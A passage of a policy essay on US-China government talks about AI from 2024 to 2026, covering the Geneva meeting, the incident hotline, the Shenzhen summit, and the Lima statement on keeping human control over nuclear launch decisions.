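Kissinger and Allison may have made the idea of talks more respectable, particularly in Beijing, where Kissinger had influence. Crediting them with more than that would require testimony from someone who drafted the agenda.

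### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the Woodside summit. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Brookings, this mismatch pulled the discussion toward political and trade complaints.

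An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar explanation for the failure: the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese wanted the export controls lifted. The presidents could have prevented some of this by agreeing on an agenda at Woodside.

Brookings says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, a narrower subject than the extreme risks Carnegie describes. Both American accounts explain the failure from the American point of view. A Chinese official might reply that export controls belonged in talks about AI because they determine how much AI China can build.

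Under one possible trade, "chips for safety", Washington would ease its chip controls and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. The United States rejected this in 2024. The Chinese delegation therefore had little to gain from the talks, and the American experts had few technical counterparts.

The governments did not hold another official dialogue on AI safety for two years. Still, the newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva meeting with producing a later agreement, presumably the Lima statement, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If that is right, the meeting was of some use even though the two sides were badly matched.

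### Allison's advice to Trump

The talks had lapsed by the time Allison gave his December 2024 interview, a month before Trump returned to office. He said the new administration "should pick up where Biden's left off" and discuss the three subjects that he and Kissinger had proposed for Biden and Xi. The Geneva meeting, however, seems to have stalled before getting far with them. Allison also wanted scientists who develop large models to speak to one another alongside the official talks.

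Allison acknowledged that many Americans considered such talks a "fool's errand" while their own strategists were still struggling to understand AI. He answered that the Cold War superpowers had not understood nuclear technology either when they began talking. This is a good reply to people who think it is too early to talk, but it does not address the problem in Geneva, where the two delegations had clear but different goals.

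He also predicted that Trump would build on the San Francisco foundation "with greater ambition", citing Trump's remark that the two countries could together solve all the world's problems. Trump did revive the AI talks, but only 17 months later, after the confrontations of spring 2025, which a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls "dizzying".

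### The talks resume

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent named the coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important results, aisafetychina reported.

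DigiChina's contributor notes that Washington had eased some of its chip controls, including those on Nvidia's H200, while keeping tight control of the best chips and the machines that make them. China may have found it easier to talk about AI after getting part of what it wanted, though there is no evidence that the two governments traded looser controls for talks.

AI next came up in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in the United States for an eighth round of trade talks. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI.

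The ministry's full statement is accurate, even though the Geneva talks took place more than two years earlier. This was the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports in its text. Headlines that omit that qualification wrongly suggest that the two governments had never discussed AI before.

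The change of setting may matter more than the numbering. In 2024 security and foreign policy officials led the American side. In 2026 Bessent and He, who are much more senior, handled AI alongside tariffs. They can settle more, but they also have more chances to use AI safety as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute.

### The September agreement and the incident line

Xi visited Washington later that month, and the governments published nearly matching accounts of what they had agreed on AI. Both appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

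| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident line | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American name for the talks does not mean that they cover only machines far more capable than people. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government continued to write "AI".

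The agreement went further than Woodside by giving the talks a name and a deadline and committing both governments to setting up the incident line. Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the September trade round as the dialogue's first session.

They had left the details for November. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said there had been too little time in September for specific problems, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a Chinese state-media account. The post sets out three subjects for the next session:

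- **Grading risks.** The two countries would need a common definition of a major risk and of a serious loss of control over a model.
- **Reporting incidents.** They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a country failed to report one.
- **Widening the discussion.** China should take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries should have a voice.

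Bessent's plans only partly overlapped with these. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted a direct channel for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents.

The line is the most concrete product of the talks so far, but the Chinese post shows how much it still lacks. It is of little use if each government defines an emergency differently. Consequences for failing to report would also make it more than the voluntary confidence-building measure Lonergan describes. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*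 (2026).

### Shenzhen and the November deadline

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. Afterwards he announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried his remarks.

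The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He does not mention the military, and Xinhua reports no agreement on military AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

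It is unclear whether the two governments held the dialogue by its deadline. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese readout mentions a session in Shenzhen. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may count their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

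### Why the new talks might do better

Sceptics can point to the Geneva talks, which took six months to arrange and led to no second session, and to Trump's comments in September. When he agreed to the incident line that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A president with that view may be willing to hold talks only as long as they change nothing. Brookings also warns that the two governments could again send mismatched delegations.

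The best reply is that the danger has become more concrete. In 2024 the Americans wanted to discuss risks that were largely hypothetical. By May 2026, as the Carnegie Endowment article notes, GPT-5.5 and Mythos had found long-missed security flaws, and Bessent was warning of AI attacks on American banks. Carnegie expects Chinese models to have similar abilities soon, and a criminal could use a model from either country to attack targets anywhere. Carnegie still thinks Washington should refuse any deal that trades chips for safety.

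Talks could also be useful without an agreement. Former American officials argued in July that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This is a weaker case than Allison's, and it may worry Beijing. If Beijing expects Washington to use the talks for intelligence, it has a reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology.

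China now seems less inclined to make cooperation with the US depend on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls again to cover foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Xi met Trump anyway and called for closer coordination on AI safety. But if the November session was delayed, the new controls may be one reason.

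## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi last met as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, during an Asia-Pacific summit. Afterwards the White House wrote that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

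### The wording

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later called this a joint statement, but each government published it in its own readout. Brookings notes that it "did not amount to a formal agreement". The American and Chinese versions match much more closely than the two governments' readouts did after Woodside, so officials had probably agreed on the wording in advance.

Beijing released three versions within four hours. The main readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits the American text's next sentence, on developing military AI prudently and responsibly. A spokesperson's summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both. Xinhua, the state news agency, added to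 the wording in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), where the presidents want human control "instead of AI". The official sentence does not mention AI, so taken literally it also rules out a simple automatic trigger without AI.

The presidents affirmed a "need" for human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. They did not define human control, provide any way to check on each other, or mention AI that gives early warning of an attack or advises commanders. Press accounts often made the statement sound firmer than it was. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, for example, reported an agreement that humans would make any decision to deploy nuclear weapons.

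### A human decision on an AI's advice

Suppose a country uses AI to combine its satellite and radar data, and the system issues a false warning, with high confidence, that missiles are on their way. A second AI system draws up three possible responses and ranks a nuclear strike first. The president has ten minutes, no independent information about the reported attack and no time to ask how either system reached its conclusion. He picks the first option and gives the order himself.

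The literal wording of the Lima statement allows this, because a human made the decision and could have refused. But if control means more than the power to say yes or no, the president hardly had it, because AI had determined both what he believed and which choices he saw. Biden and Xi did not say which meaning they intended. Their sentence on prudence in military AI applies to both systems, but they did not specify what prudence requires.

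American policy was already broader. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. People would therefore have to be involved in producing the warning too. The Lima statement covers only the decision, the step a government is least likely to hand to a machine.

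### How China came to agree

Sullivan described the negotiations in a January 2026 Asialink article. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, though he concedes that it may look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since hardly any reasonable person would want AI to control nuclear weapons.

Sullivan gives two reasons. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, whatever their content. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing with Washington, Beijing would publicly differ from Moscow. If he is right about Russia, the statement had a diplomatic downside for China even though it required no change to China's nuclear forces.

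China's reasons for changing its mind are less clear. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter said that China had refused that autumn to sign a Seoul conference document ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, Sullivan referred the reporter to Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today." As a negotiator, he also had an interest in showing that the result was hard to get.

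### The Brookings-Tsinghua talks

The principle had already appeared in a Track II dialogue. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts to discuss AI and national security. The experts met in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. They had completed eleven rounds by January 2025.

The organisers published Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* a few weeks before the official talks in Geneva and about half a year before the Lima meeting. They reported that both teams wanted people, not AI, to control the "final decision" on nuclear use and to be accountable for it. The word "final" favors the literal reading of the example above, in which the president's order is enough.

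At an event recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), participants explained how the talks worked. Early on, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were especially useful. If each country believes the other does not understand the dangers, both have an excuse to cut corners on safety, and the memos made that excuse harder to use.

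The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused an accident. Later she put Americans and Chinese on the same team to work out how an AI mistake in a conventional war might escalate. She found that the two groups could discuss AI and nuclear use through a hypothetical case when a direct conversation would have been difficult.

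Their most tangible product was a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. For the first terms, the teams compared their governments' existing definitions but did not try to agree on shared ones. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when they discussed "meaningful human control", they were also mapping how each country's technology, security culture and sense of risk shaped its understanding of the phrase. It is not surprising that the presidents left "human control" undefined if experts still found the term difficult after years of meetings.

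The organisers claim some credit for the Lima statement. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official under Biden who led the American team, said they were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, credited the glossary in particular. Neither described how the idea reached the presidents. Human control was already American policy, so the US government did not need the talks to come up with the idea.

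The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing, where officials could see that Chinese experts had accepted the principle without any harm to China. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, describes Track II as a way for private experts to explore an idea while their governments keep "total deniability", after which officials can adopt it or walk away. He also says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust.

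### Allison on launch control

Before the Lima meeting, Allison gave a reason for such a statement in the essay he wrote after the Aspen workshop. He argued that once two rivals both have nuclear weapons, each wants the other's government to keep tight control over the decision to launch them.

His example is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. The United States developed these locks so that nobody could use its weapons without the president's authorization. Allison points out that the United States then had an interest in the Soviet Union developing an equivalent. A lock on a Soviet missile also protected Americans, because a rogue officer would find it harder to start a war that neither government wanted.

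Allison uses the locks to show that the United States and China might find similar shared interests in AI. He does not apply the argument to AI in launch decisions, but it extends easily to them. A faulty AI system that could launch nuclear weapons would threaten both countries, just as a rogue officer would, so each country benefits if the other leaves launch decisions to humans.

This also suggests why a statement without inspections might be worth something. A country that secretly gave launch authority to a machine would endanger itself too, so it usually has little to gain by cheating. The exception is a country that fears a first strike could kill its leaders before they can respond. It might want to guarantee retaliation by making it automatic, so keeping a promise of human control would require real restraint. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it has more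 reason to worry about a first strike.

Like the Lima statement, the locks cannot stop a president who believes a false warning, because a permissive action link only blocks people who lack the code, and the president has it.

Two days after the Lima meeting, Allison discussed AI with Eric Schmidt at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to Russia Matters' summary, both thought the United States and China could agree to keep humans in control of decisions to deploy weapons. They also called for international agreements to ban weapons that make their own decisions. These proposals go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. Yet they also wanted countries to rebuild their defenses around autonomous systems, citing Ukraine's success with drones. The two positions are compatible if a person still decides when these systems attack.

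The summary does not mention Lima. Allison does not seem to have commented publicly on the statement, though he clearly supported its principle in the Aspen essay and the Harvard discussion.

### Whether it counts as arms control

The Lima statement just about qualifies as arms control if the term includes any limit that rivals accept on how they use weapons. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he was talking about arms control, he defined the term more narrowly, as concerning how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He classed the statement as "nuclear risk reduction", which covers all the ways of avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, and he also considered it an agreement on AI safety.

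A more serious doubt is whether the statement restrains anyone. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of either country giving AI control of its nuclear weapons. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" about these subjects. On that account, reaching an agreement was as valuable as its content.

A better defense of the statement's content is that the promise could be harder to negotiate later. In his article on the negotiations, Sullivan wrote that AI is shortening the time in which militaries make decisions. As that time shrinks, governments may feel more pressure to let machines act, so a promise that requires little of them today could require more later. Kissinger and Allison similarly wanted limits on AI before states built it into their security systems. But the pressure will probably affect warning and advice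 first, and the Lima statement covers neither.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire calls the Lima commitment "sensible and important" but does not think it can serve as a model for harder agreements, which would have to limit China's development of AI. McGuire led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military use.

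McGuire's doubts come partly from China's view of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to the United States. McGuire expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI the same way, and he thinks it has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments.

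Xi expressed some of this distrust in Lima. According to the Chinese readout, he warned that trust would suffer if the United States "always says one thing but does another", and he called efforts to contain China unwise. He also repeated that Thucydides's Trap is not inevitable, disputing Allison's best-known idea at the same meeting where he endorsed human control of nuclear weapons.

China also has practical reasons for caution. It appears to be racing for nuclear parity before it negotiates, and it is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control needs, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. Openness about a smaller arsenal could help a stronger rival plan a first strike. The Lima statement required no transparency, which avoided this problem but also makes it a poor test of whether China would accept inspections.

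McGuire also points out that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of it, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline and ban most nuclear tests. He thinks the crisis gave their leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. The Lima statement shows that China can agree to something without such a crisis, though McGuire could fairly reply that China gave up nothing it wanted.

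Defenders of the statement see it as a beginning. NHPR reported that Sullivan called it "an important first step", although the White House transcript has "an important step forward". He told reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and build from basic principles.

In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged Trump to reaffirm the commitment and have experts from both governments work out what it means in practice. That could settle cases like the false warning. They also proposed talks on conventional weapons, such as what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has proposed extending the principle to other nuclear powers, including Britain, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*.

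There is little evidence so far that the Lima statement led to any of this. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI only as a general area for cooperation, and Stokes and Remler note that no further discussions had followed by May 2026. The two governments resumed AI talks later that year, but focused on keeping powerful models from dangerous groups and on reporting incidents.

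### Whether Trump and Xi reaffirmed it

Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance the Trump administration would uphold the statement. There is no clear public sign that Trump and Xi repeated it in 2026. In September, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "always under human control", according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In Xinhua's account of his November meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, Xi repeated the point without mentioning nuclear weapons.

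The closest thing to a reaffirmation came from Treasury Secretary Bessent after Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne reported. This would cover the Lima commitment if both governments accept his description, since a nuclear strike is a major military action. But Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and the Chinese readout does not confirm his account.

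Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action than the Lima statement, but it may require less of the people in charge, because he spoke of humans being "involved", whereas Biden and Xi spoke of human control. An officer who approves an AI's target list without reading it is still involved. If that is enough, the agreement is weak evidence against McGuire's view that neither country will give up AI's advantages in conventional war.
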